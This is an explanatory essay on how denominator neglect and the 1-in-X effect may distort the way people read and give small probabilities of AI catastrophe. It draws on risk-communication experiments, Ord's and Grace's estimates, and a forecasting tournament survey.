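# Denominator neglect and ratio bias in communicating small AI catastrophe probabilities

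## The bias and the AI-risk numbers it may distort

Denominator neglect, also called ratio bias, is the tendency to judge a ratio mainly by its top number and give too little weight to the bottom one. Suppose one raffle drum holds 100 tickets, 10 of them winners, and another holds 10 tickets, one of them a winner. The chance of winning is 10% with either drum, but 10 in 100 feels larger than 1 in 10 to a person who mostly notices the winning tickets. The bias can even lead people to take the worse bet. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* describes an experiment by the psychologists Denes-Raj and Epstein in which most participants chose 8 chances in 100 of winning over 1 in 10.

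People who study or build AI now publish probabilities that it will cause human extinction or something comparable. Two of the best-known figures are 5% and 1 in 10. A journalist can report the first as 5%, 1 in 20 or 50 in 1,000. If readers respond mainly to the top number, the choice of format makes the same claim more or less alarming.

### The formats

Much of the research on presenting risks comes from medicine. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a review for people who design leaflets and tools for patients, distinguishes a frequency format, which gives a count out of a total (5 in 100), from a percentage format (5%). A writer can also use bookmakers' odds. For a probability *p*, the X in "1 in X" is 1/*p*, the count per thousand is 1,000 × *p*, and the odds against are (1 − *p*)/*p* to 1.

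| Percentage | 1 in X | N in 1,000 | Odds against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 50 in 1,000 | 19 to 1 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 100 in 1,000 | 9 to 1 |

When a risk doubles from 5% to 10%, the count per thousand also doubles, from 50 to 100. But "1 in 20" becomes "1 in 10", and the odds against fall from 19:1 to 9:1, so readers of these two formats have to remember that a larger number means a smaller danger.

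Trevena and colleagues report strong evidence that "1 in X" statements with changing denominators are harder to understand and make risks seem higher, and they advise against them for every purpose. Denominator neglect alone would predict that "50 in 1,000" frightens people most and "1 in 20" least, and this evidence counts against the second part of that prediction. So the bias does not by itself determine whether a given format makes a risk seem higher or lower.

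### What the AI numbers measure

The 1 in 10 figure is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice* (2020), of the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" over the next 100 years. His estimate for all causes combined is 1 in 6. Ord defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. This includes extinction, a collapse with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. Writing that Ord sees a 1 in 10 chance of AI killing everyone therefore misstates his estimate, which also covers futures in which people are still alive.

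The book also gives no exact definition of "unaligned," according to the same review, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is therefore unclear whether the 1 in 10 includes, for example, an AI system that faithfully obeys a malicious group.

In the caption to the book's table of estimates, Ord tells readers to trust only the order of magnitude, since "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI that means roughly 3% to 30%. According to the forum post, even this is surprisingly confident for such a subject. Rounding alone would produce a margin of about a factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 is about 1 in 32, and the halfway point between 1 in 10 and certainty is about 1 in 3, so everything between those two points rounds to 1 in 10. If Ord rounded the AI figure to the nearest power of ten, a best guess of 5% would also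 have appeared in the table as 1 in 10. The difference between "1 in 20" and "1 in 10" is well within Ord's margin of error, even if it feels sharp to a reader.

The book also gives its estimates as "1 in X" with several different values of X, a format the medical reviewers advise against. Ord had a decent reason, since the estimates range from 1 in 6 to 1 in a billion, and with a common denominator the AI entry would have read 100 million in 1 billion.

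In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord called his earlier figures rounded best guesses, said that "none of them have moved that far", and offered no replacements. He judged the overall picture on AI mixed because the race between companies had made things worse, better governance had improved them, and the shift to language models had both helped and hurt. The 1 in 10 figure therefore still dates from a text he had finished by late 2019.

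The 5% comes from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. On that assumption, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to a long-run outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". When the surveyors asked more directly about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, the medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Unlike Ord's figure, the 5% is conditional on such machines existing. A respondent who answered 5% but gave such machines only an 80% chance of ever existing, and saw no other route to disaster, would have an overall probability of 4%. The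 question also set no deadline.

Both figures often circulate under the label p(doom), or "probability of doom", which is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions differ. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say the term typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century, and they treat the probability of extinction given the arrival of transformative AI as a separate quantity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a broader usage that includes permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization, and notes that there is no standard method for calculating the probability. With so little to constrain their estimates, experts disagree widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with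 Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero.

Some of the best-known statements leave out the deadline. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts "about a 50% chance" on everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI; Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, names the outcome and the cause but no date. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, did give one. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Hubinger's estimate that AI could kill all humans as ">10% within the next decade". (Questions about p(doom) had reached the general press by September 2026, as Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported.)

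Hubinger's 10% and Ord's 1 in 10 are the same number in two formats, but they make very different claims. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years at at least 10%, while Ord's figure is a central guess for a wider set of outcomes over a hundred years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of the possible routes to extinction, holds that estimates with different horizons, conditions or endpoints cannot be combined directly. A test of how format affects readers therefore has to present the same claim in both formats, or it will mix up the effect of the format with the effect of the claim.

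### One event and nothing to count

Most advice on how to express risks in writing assumes that there are cases to count. *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* illustrates the frequency view of probability with a dangerous dog. On this view, the chance that a walk with the dog ends in an accident is the share of comparable walks that end in one. The comparable cases are called the reference class. For an airline they might be flights, for a drug the patients who took it, and for a power plant the years of reactor operation. People can disagree about whether to count walks by all owners of dangerous breeds or only by experienced ones, but in either case there are walks to count.

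An AI catastrophe that ended humanity could happen at most once, and there are no past cases. Freitas Groff (2023) borrowed reference classes from elsewhere to estimate a starting probability of human extinction by 2070 from artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental work. The estimates varied more than a thousandfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes were chosen and combined. This exercise can help people think about the risk, but it doesn't establish what the "10" in "1 in 10" counts.

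The figure expresses a degree of belief. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 1 in 10 expects it about as strongly as they would expect to draw the one black ball from an urn of ten. People disagree about whether such beliefs should be given a number at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls the practice "pseudo-quantification". One argument for numbers is that "10% by 2035" gives other people something definite to disagree with, which "a serious risk" does not. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, seems to see merit in both positions. In a BBC interview that Harford cites, he called a p(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The usual check on forecasters is also of little help here. To avoid vague predictions, the psychologist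 Philip Tetlock fixed a measurable outcome and a deadline, then waited for the result. Harford points out that waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a prediction that everybody will die.

A newspaper reader who sees "1 in 10" without this background has to guess what is being counted. The best evidence on how people guess comes from rain forecasts. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in public places in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on 3 out of 10 days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that reading, but only a third to a fifth of people did in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, where the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Several people thought that 3 in 10 meteorologists expected rain. The same paper describes a psychiatrist who warned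 patients on Prozac of a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. He meant the share of patients who would have problems, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

Most of these misreadings turn an uncertain event into a certain but partial one. For example, people take a chance of rain to mean that it will definitely rain, but only for part of the day. The parallel mistake with AI would be to take a "1 in 10" chance of extinction to mean that one person in ten will die. The rain and Prozac examples make it reasonable to infer, though they don't show, that people make this mistake. The mistake would matter. With about 8 billion people alive, a reader who made it would expect a certain loss of 800 million people and more than 7 billion survivors, when the estimate means a 10% chance that nobody survives and a 90% chance that extinction doesn't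 happen.

The two cases are easy to confuse because the expected number of deaths is the same in both. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) properly uses this sort of arithmetic to calculate that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives in expectation. No actual future contains those eight million people as a separate group, because either everybody survives the danger or nobody does.

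Some forecasts contain both a probability and a share of the population. AIRO, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting, estimates the probability of disasters of various sizes, up to the loss of 10% of the world's population. Harford reports that its estimate of the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 is below 5%. With both percentages written out, that is a less than 5% chance that more than 10% of people die.

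Medicine has a standard remedy for such confusion, but it doesn't work for AI catastrophe. Trevena and colleagues prefer "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" to "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because the first names the people and the period. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a recent review on bone fractures, likewise favors "X out of 100 people like you". Applied to AI catastrophe, that template produces the misreading itself, that X out of 100 people will suffer the catastrophe. A writer can still state the outcome and the deadline, but must either omit the reference class or use an imaginary one, such as 100 possible futures. When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked about rain, a young woman in Athens came up with a similar class unprompted: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

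A writer who expresses AI risk as a number of imagined futures can pick whatever denominator sounds right, because nothing about AI favors 10 futures over 1,000. A doctor reporting on a trial with 200 patients, by contrast, has some reason to say "10 in 200". The writer's freer choice creates more opportunity for denominator neglect to affect how readers judge the risk.

### Receiving a number and producing one

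People are usually given these probabilities, but some surveys ask them to provide their own estimates, a procedure called elicitation. The way a risk is written can affect both how likely or worrying it seems to readers and what answer survey respondents give, but evidence about one effect is weak evidence about the other.

In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) tested ways of telling people in the UK their risk of dying if they caught the virus. They recommend percentages as the main format, with a count out of 10,000 alongside for balance, because the count makes the same risk seem higher. Their participants judged a risk that the researchers had given them, whereas the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues had to estimate the probability themselves.

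Denominator neglect mainly affects people who are shown a ratio. Someone who has not yet answered a question has no numerator to react to, unless the form supplies part of a ratio, such as a blank followed by "in 1,000". Other influences matter more at that stage, including anchoring, the pull of a number or scale already in view on a person's answer. A person might find "50 in 1,000" more frightening than "5%" and still give the same probability on either kind of form. And if a new form lowered the typical answer from 5% to 1%, that would not show that anyone was less worried.

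Published figures usually begin as a researcher's answer to a question worded one way, which a journalist then rewords for readers. Changing "5%" to "1 in 20" in a headline may raise or lower readers' alarm, but it cannot undo any effect the original question's wording had on the researcher's answer.

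## Experiments on how the same risk is written

Most experiments on number formats study people who read a probability, and only a few study people who produce one. Typically the researcher writes one risk in two or more formats, shows each version to a different group, and asks how likely or dangerous the event seems. In some designs everyone sees every version. The results cover only the formats compared, so a test of "1 in 20" against "5 in 100" doesn't show how either compares with "5%". Nearly all of this work concerns gambles and medical risks.

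### Larger and smaller counts

Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) reported the experiment already mentioned, in which many people passed up a 1 in 10 chance of winning for worse odds, in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*. Participants drew from bowls of jelly beans and won $1 if they drew a red one. Those who chose the worse odds said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. An AI catastrophe is a loss, so the trials in which participants lost $1 for drawing a red bean are more relevant. Those trials showed a similar but weaker effect.

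Yamagishi (1997) showed the same pattern with causes of death. Participants rated the risk of well-known causes from mortality rates, and each participant saw rates both per 100 people and per 10,000. Bonner and Newell (2008) report in *How to make a risk seem riskier* that participants rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. They also describe a 2006 experiment by Pinto-Prades and colleagues on a medical treatment that might kill the patient. People who saw the deaths per 100 accepted the treatment up to a 37.1% chance of death, while people who saw them per 1,000 accepted it only up to 17.6%.

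*Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) compared risks written as counts with risks written as percentages. Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read about a patient, "Mr. Jones", who might become violent after leaving the hospital. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) reports that 41% of the clinicians who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those who read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so.

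A gap of 20 percentage points is large for this literature, but it may not hold for everyone. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up survey of 226 clinical psychologists, found that writing the risk as a count made clinicians more cautious only if they worked in forensic facilities.

The original study also had clinicians estimate the likelihood of violence themselves, on either a frequency scale or a probability scale. The questionnaire went to all 1,487 members of a professional academy, and 409 replied. Clinicians who used the frequency scale gave lower estimates, but at any given estimate they judged the patient to be a higher risk than those who used the probability scale did.

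*Frequency or total number?* (Jie, 2022) tested a wider range of formats by asking online participants to imagine a business trip to a country of 1 billion people, where one in 10,000 had COVID-19. Among 622 participants, the risk seemed about the same whether it was written as "1 in 10,000" or as an equal ratio with a numerator of 10, 100 or 1,000. It seemed somewhat higher once the numerator reached 10,000, but did not rise further with larger numerators. This single increase was statistically significant only in one-sided tests, and it differs from the steady climb that simple denominator neglect predicts.

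The differences were much clearer at the extremes. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants in a later experiment rated the risk at 49 on average if they read that 100,000 people in total had the virus, and at 27 if they read that the infection rate was 0.0001. The format can therefore change people's ratings a lot, but this result is weak evidence about how people read "5%", since a decimal with three zeros after the point is much harder to read than a percentage.

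In January 2020, before China had regular case reports, Jie also asked 119 people there to predict both the eventual number of infections nationwide and the number per 100,000. About 53% gave a per-100,000 answer that was too high to match their national total, and only 12% gave one that was too low.

### The 1-in-X effect

In seven experiments on medical risks, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011), in *The 1-in-X effect on the subjective assessment of medical probabilities*, found that people judged "1 in 200" to be bigger and more alarming than "5 in 1,000". This is the opposite of what would happen if people simply followed the top number. The result held across several populations, probabilities and medical conditions. Adding a verbal analogy did not help, but the effect disappeared when participants saw an icon array, a grid of small figures with the affected ones marked.

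Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, ran five replications, three of which gave no statistically significant result. They then pooled their data with the original experiments, for a total of 11 comparisons and 1,131 people. The pooled effect was a Hedges' *g* of 0.42, which is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average reader of "1 in X" gave a higher rating than about 66% of the people who read the other version. Sirota and colleagues concluded that the effect is real but smaller than earlier work had suggested. People who were good with numbers were just as prone to it.

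Sirota and Juanchich (2019), in *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, tested whether the effect also changes people's decisions. They ran three experiments with 1,912 UK adults, each of whom saw only one format.

| Imagined risk | Formats | Perceived probability (1 to 11) | Chose to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria on a trip to Kenya (605 people) | 1 in 13 / 10 in 130 | 6.3 / 5.2 | 39.3% / 30.8% |
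| Side effects of a steroid (605 people) | 1 in 20 / 5 in 100 | 5.1 / 3.8 | 53.0% / 41.2% |
| Side effects of a steroid (702 people) | 1 in 20 / 10 in 200 | 5.2 / 4.9 | 57.6% / 56.6% |

Across the three experiments, the effect on perceived probability was about *g* = 0.36, and the odds of avoiding the risk were 1.32 times as high with "1 in X". The last experiment found no significant effect on either measure, which is a little worrying because its sample came closest to the UK adult population. Sirota and Juanchich state that "1 in X" led to 12 extra cautious decisions per 100 people, but their percentages imply about 7, probably because of an error in the pooled totals. The figure they use for people who avoided the risk after reading "1 in X" equals the number in the other group who did not avoid it.

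Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) used real money instead of hypothetical choices in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*. They gave 1,039 British participants £1 each. Participants could accept a certain loss of a few pence or play a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. In three experiments, the certain loss was 5 pence, equal to the lottery's average loss, and participants chose without first rating the probability. In these experiments, 46% played when the risk was written as "1 in 20" and 63% played when it was written as "5 in 100". The effect disappeared when the certain loss rose to 7 pence, which made the lottery clearly the better deal (74% and 70% played, respectively). This suggests that the format matters most when the two options are close in value.

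The effect also appears when people answer in numbers. *"1-in-X" bias* (Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon, 2018) reports five experiments with 975 people, some of whom read a disease risk and then estimated it numerically. Those who read it as "1 in X" overestimated it by more than those who read it in another form.

### Why the format might matter

The most common explanation of why counts seem worse than percentages is that counts bring frightening images to mind. A clinician who reads that 20 out of 100 patients will be violent pictures violent patients and treats the resulting fear as a clue to how large the risk is. The 80 peaceful patients produce no comparable picture, so they do little to offset that fear. A "20% chance" brings to mind one patient, who will probably do nothing. Slovic, Peters and colleagues describe follow-up studies that fit this account. Clinicians who read percentages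 had fairly harmless images of one person, while those who read counts had images such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone." Vivid descriptions of violence also made clinicians more cautious in *Communicating Violence Risk*, though again only in forensic facilities.

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd attribute denominator neglect more to reasoning. In their fuzzy-trace theory, people have trouble with classes that sit inside other classes, such as the red beans among all the beans in a bowl. To compare two bowls, a person has to relate the red beans to all the beans in each bowl and then compare the two results. It is much easier to compare only the numbers of red beans. On this account, people may understand ratios well and still lose track of the larger class, so a picture that shows both classes together should help. Icon arrays do this, and Pighin and colleagues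 cite earlier evidence that they reduce denominator neglect.

Neither account explains the 1-in-X effect, because both imply that "5 in 100" should seem riskier than "1 in 20". The leading explanation is that a single case is easier to picture. A reader of "1 in 20" can imagine one unlucky person in a small room, and the ease of imagining this makes the risk seem greater.

Savadori and Pighin (2025), in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, tested this idea in ten preregistered experiments, mostly with "1 in 50" and "20 in 1000". Participants found "1 in 50" easier to visualize and could more easily think of real-life examples for it. "3 in 50" had no such advantage over "60 in 1000", so the effect seems specific to the number one. The experiments did not support the explanation that a single victim attracts more empathy. Barilli (2010), in *When 1 in 200 is higher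 than 5 in 1000*, had also found no support for an explanation based on feelings.

Savadori and Pighin conclude that ease of picturing is the main cause of the effect, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. If it were, making a case easier to picture should change the size of the effect. Researchers tried replacing an obscure disease with COVID-19 and asking people to visualize a group with its sick members, but neither change made a detectable difference.

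### Incentives and understanding

Carelessness probably explains some ratio bias, but people still show the bias when they have a reason to try. Bonner and Newell cite a 2007 experiment by Dale and colleagues in which paying people for good choices may have reduced the number of bad ones but did not remove the bias. Nobody pays newspaper readers to interpret a probability of AI catastrophe correctly, so experiments without incentives may be the better guide to how they react.

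The evidence is mixed on another argument for counts, which is that people understand them better even though they are more alarming. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, reports that Joslyn and Nichols found in 2009 that people understood a weather forecast better as a probability ("10% chance") than as a frequency ("1 time in 10"), contrary to earlier research. In other experiments from the same group, the format mattered much less than whether the wording matched the task. People deciding whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots made few errors when told the chance of winds above that speed, but far more when told the chance of winds *below* it.

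Weather forecasts are a better comparison for estimates of AI catastrophe than most medical risks, because a forecast also concerns one future event. On this evidence, a writer can't assume that changing "10%" to "1 in 10" will make the estimate clearer.

### "1 in 10", "10 in 100" and "10%"

Ord's estimate for AI, 1 in 10, is a good test case because the two biases predict opposite reactions to it. Under ratio bias, "1 in 10" should alarm people less than "10 in 100", but under the 1-in-X effect it should alarm them more. Pighin and colleagues write that researchers have not yet established when each bias prevails.

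It is also possible that neither has much effect at this level. Jie describes experiments by Price and Matthews (2009) that kept the risk fixed at 10% or 30% and varied the denominator from 10 to 1,000. When participants could see both parts of the ratio, changing the denominator had no detectable effect on their judgments.

Differences in design may explain part of the conflict. In the jelly-bean experiments and in Yamagishi's, each participant saw both kinds of ratio, which encourages people to compare the top numbers. In the 1-in-X experiments, each participant usually saw only one. A newspaper reader also usually sees one, so "1 in 10" is more likely to be the slightly more alarming version, if there is any difference. This inference is tentative, because participants in Pinto-Prades's treatment experiment also seem to have seen a single denominator, yet they showed a strong ratio bias.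 Jie's participants each saw one format and showed no significant 1-in-X effect, though at a far smaller probability.

"10%" is a separate comparison, and fewer experiments bear on it.

| Comparison | Evidence | Which seemed larger or riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Larger count / smaller count | Denes-Raj and Epstein; Yamagishi; Pinto-Prades and colleagues | Larger count |
| 1 in X / equal ratio with a larger top number | Pighin and colleagues; Sirota and colleagues; Sirota and Juanchich | 1 in X, by a small margin and not in every experiment |
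| Count out of 100 / percentage | Slovic and colleagues | Count out of 100 |
| 1 in X / percentage | Oudhoff and Timmermans; Dickson and colleagues | 1 in X |

Neither experiment in the last row closely matches a statement about catastrophe. Oudhoff and Timmermans (2015), as summarized by Pighin and colleagues, asked about a chance of *winning* a lottery. More people wanted a ticket when the chance was written as "1 in 27" than as "37 in 1000" or "3.7%".

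In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, Dickson, Espa and colleagues (2024) asked 534 residents of Trento, Italy, about the rise in the immigrant share of the population. The rise seemed larger when written as 1 in 40 to 1 in 15 than as 2.5% to 6.6%. But this may be because 40 and 15 are further apart than 2.5 and 6.6, in which case the result would not show how people read a single figure. Dickson and colleagues also mention an earlier Italian study that found no 1-in-X effect.

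Still, these results are all in the same direction, and Sirota and Juanchich write that earlier studies consistently found higher perceived probabilities for "1 in X" than for percentages. "10%" is therefore probably the least alarming of the three versions. It is much less certain whether "1 in 10" or "10 in 100" is the most alarming.

### From patients to extinction

None of these experiments concerned AI. A direct test would take one claim, with the outcome and the deadline fixed, give it to randomly chosen readers as "5%", "5 in 100" or "1 in 20", and ask how worried they were. (One public survey on AI extinction did switch from percentages to "1 in X", but it changed how people gave their own estimates.)

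The result may well be different for AI. In the medical experiments, the top number counts people, such as patients who have hallucinations or travelers who catch malaria. In "a 1 in 10 chance of extinction", the 1 stands for a possible future, which is much harder to picture than one sick person. A reader might still picture one person in ten dying. The format would then affect the reader's feelings as usual, but those feelings would be about an event that nobody predicted.

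Extinction is also far more emotional than the side effects of a steroid. Slovic, Peters and colleagues cite research by Rottenstreich and Hsee showing that when an outcome is emotionally powerful, people's reactions barely change even between a 1% and a 99% chance. In the experiments by Sirota and Juanchich where the format affected decisions, it did so entirely by changing how likely the harm seemed. If dread of extinction hardly depends on how likely it seems, rewriting "5%" as "1 in 20" could raise the perceived probability without making readers much more worried.

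However, Pighin and colleagues report that the 1-in-X effect seems to be especially strong for probabilities around 5%, the median answer that the AI researchers gave.

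## Surveys that asked for the probability of AI catastrophe in different ways

Rewording the description of a risk usually changes readers' judgments only modestly, but changing how a survey asks for a probability can change the answers far more. In one case, a new form of the question lowered the public's typical estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000.

### The tournament's public survey

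The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together experts on threats such as AI and nuclear weapons and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Both groups estimated the chances of global disasters and tried to persuade each other. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison.

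The graduates first answered in percentages. Their median estimates for 2100 fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, so they didn't look unusual. The institute then surveyed the same group again, using a form that listed ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster.

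| Outcome by 2100 | Median, percentage form | Median, "1 in X" form with examples | First median ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

On the second form, the median respondent thought AI extinction only a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president.

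Argument changed the views of the tournament's own participants much less. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters had substantially changed the other side's views after four months of discussion. The AI experts' median probability of AI extinction fell only from 6% to 3%.

The institute went back to the same people, so differences between groups can't explain the drop. But it changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the drop each caused. Respondents may also have taken the second form's list of rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high.

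A follow-up gives some reason to think the examples affected the answers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*) that his team removed the lowest probabilities from the list and asked again. Several respondents chose the lowest number left. Karger wasn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or just meant that the risk is very low. If they meant the latter, they were placing the risk at the bottom of a list and hardly estimating its probability.

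Examples can also improve an estimate. During the same interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the host, for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, well above the lightning figure and close to the correct answer of around 1 in 50,000. One guess is weak evidence, and estimates of AI extinction risk can't be checked against a known answer.

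### Does "5%" mean something smaller?

In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the forum writer titotal argued that anchoring affected both sets of answers. Tiny example probabilities lower people's estimates, while a request for a percentage raises them by making people think of the numbers from 1 to 99. People usually see percentages in election forecasts and long odds in lotteries. Someone who considers AI extinction possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write 2% on one form and 1 in several million on the other without changing their mind.

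titotal added that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels like a low estimate and a 1 in 1,000 chance like a high one. This resembles the 1-in-X effect, and it would lead people to pick a larger X to express the same mild concern. However, the 1-in-X effect is much too small to explain a factor of 600,000.

Karger gave an example of a percentage that seems to have meant "unlikely". Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a *New York Times* podcast for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan wanted to be an optimist and lean toward a lower risk, and then said "maybe like 15%".

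An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, admitted that the size of the effect had surprised the team but expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. titotal agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. If the new form lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI by only three orders of magnitude, the result would be about 1 in 260,000. As of Karger's September 2024 interview, the institute had not yet tried the examples on the experts or the superforecasters.

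Another commenter thought that the examples mattered more than the format and offered a small bet on it. The thread also includes a proposed experiment that could settle the question. One group would see rare events with probabilities as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The other group would see only fairly common events in the "1 in X" format, from a coin flip down to a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. The tiny answers should come from the percentage group if the examples caused the drop, and from the "1 in X" group if the format did.

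Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI extinction. In late 2025, a researcher at the institute wrote that LEAP, its panel of experts who forecast AI progress, includes tests of framing and that the results would follow. Those results don't seem to be out yet.

The closest available evidence comes from three studies of other unlikely hazards, in which psychologists asked for estimates on different scales, such as "1 in X" and "X in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and showing people comparison risks did not weaken the effect. So the format itself probably affects people's answers, although these studies don't show how much it contributed to the drop in the tournament survey.

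Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers that produced the well-known 5% figure, doubts that its respondents meant something much smaller. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, Grace argues that a researcher whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to give a whole number, would enter 0% or 1% and is unlikely to enter 5%. The tournament's public survey weakens this argument, because its median probability of extinction was 5% on one form and 1 in 15 million on the other, and quite a few people probably gave answers close to both.

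Grace's point that many researchers gave probabilities of 10% or more, some as high as 50%, is harder to dismiss. If "5%" is a confused way of writing a minuscule number, those higher answers also need explaining. Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not move the median, because they are already below it.

The FAQ also compares respondents by how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject most gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. If thinking about rare events made people cut their estimates drastically, this group's estimates should have been lower. The comparison isn't a clean test, because people who find AI alarming are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

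Grace knows of only one instance of the huge drop, and notes that even a reliable drop wouldn't show which answer is more accurate. That seems right, and it means there is no more reason to treat "1 in 30 million" as the public's true belief than "2%".

The institute is looking for better ways to ask for small probabilities. Karger described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on events whose probabilities researchers can check. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. In a comment on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a post about this work, one reader suggested asking for the order of magnitude first (for example, whether the chance is 1–10% or 0.1–1%) and then narrowing it down. The reader also guessed that people say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% much more often than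 the reverse, because they so rarely think about events as unlikely as 0.000001%.

### The surveys of AI researchers

For the 2023 survey, Grace's team wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and about 15% took part. Every respondent received the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, then one of three randomly assigned versions of the more direct question about extinction or disempowerment.

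| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 10% |
| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 5% |

Because chance decided who saw which question, a large gap between the medians would have to come from the wording.

The 10% is strange because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than catastrophe from AI advances in general. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The answers are stable but coarse. A 100-year limit can only lower a probability or leave it unchanged, and here it did not change the median.

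The survey can detect large wording effects. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every task decades before they could do every occupation, even though an occupation is a collection of tasks. The similar medians for extinction are therefore evidence that the 5% doesn't depend on one particular phrase.

The medians don't show whether the percentage scale affected the answers, because all three groups used it. If a scale from 0 to 100 raises answers, it does so in every group, and the medians will still agree. To test the scale's effect, the survey would have to give some researchers a different one.

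The median was also 5% among researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence for Grace's point that the 5% doesn't come from worried researchers answering the survey in greater numbers. But it also counts against the idea that experts have settled views that the form of a question can't easily shift. The survey's example of "very little" thought is "I can't remember thinking about this." Someone who chose that option was in much the same position as the college graduates in the tournament survey.

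The earlier waves, in 2016 and 2022, also had medians of 5%, with 10% again for one question in 2022. Grace ran another wave in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied on July 30, 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. They still don't seem to have appeared, so the 2023 medians are the latest in the series.

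### Text box, slider or buttons

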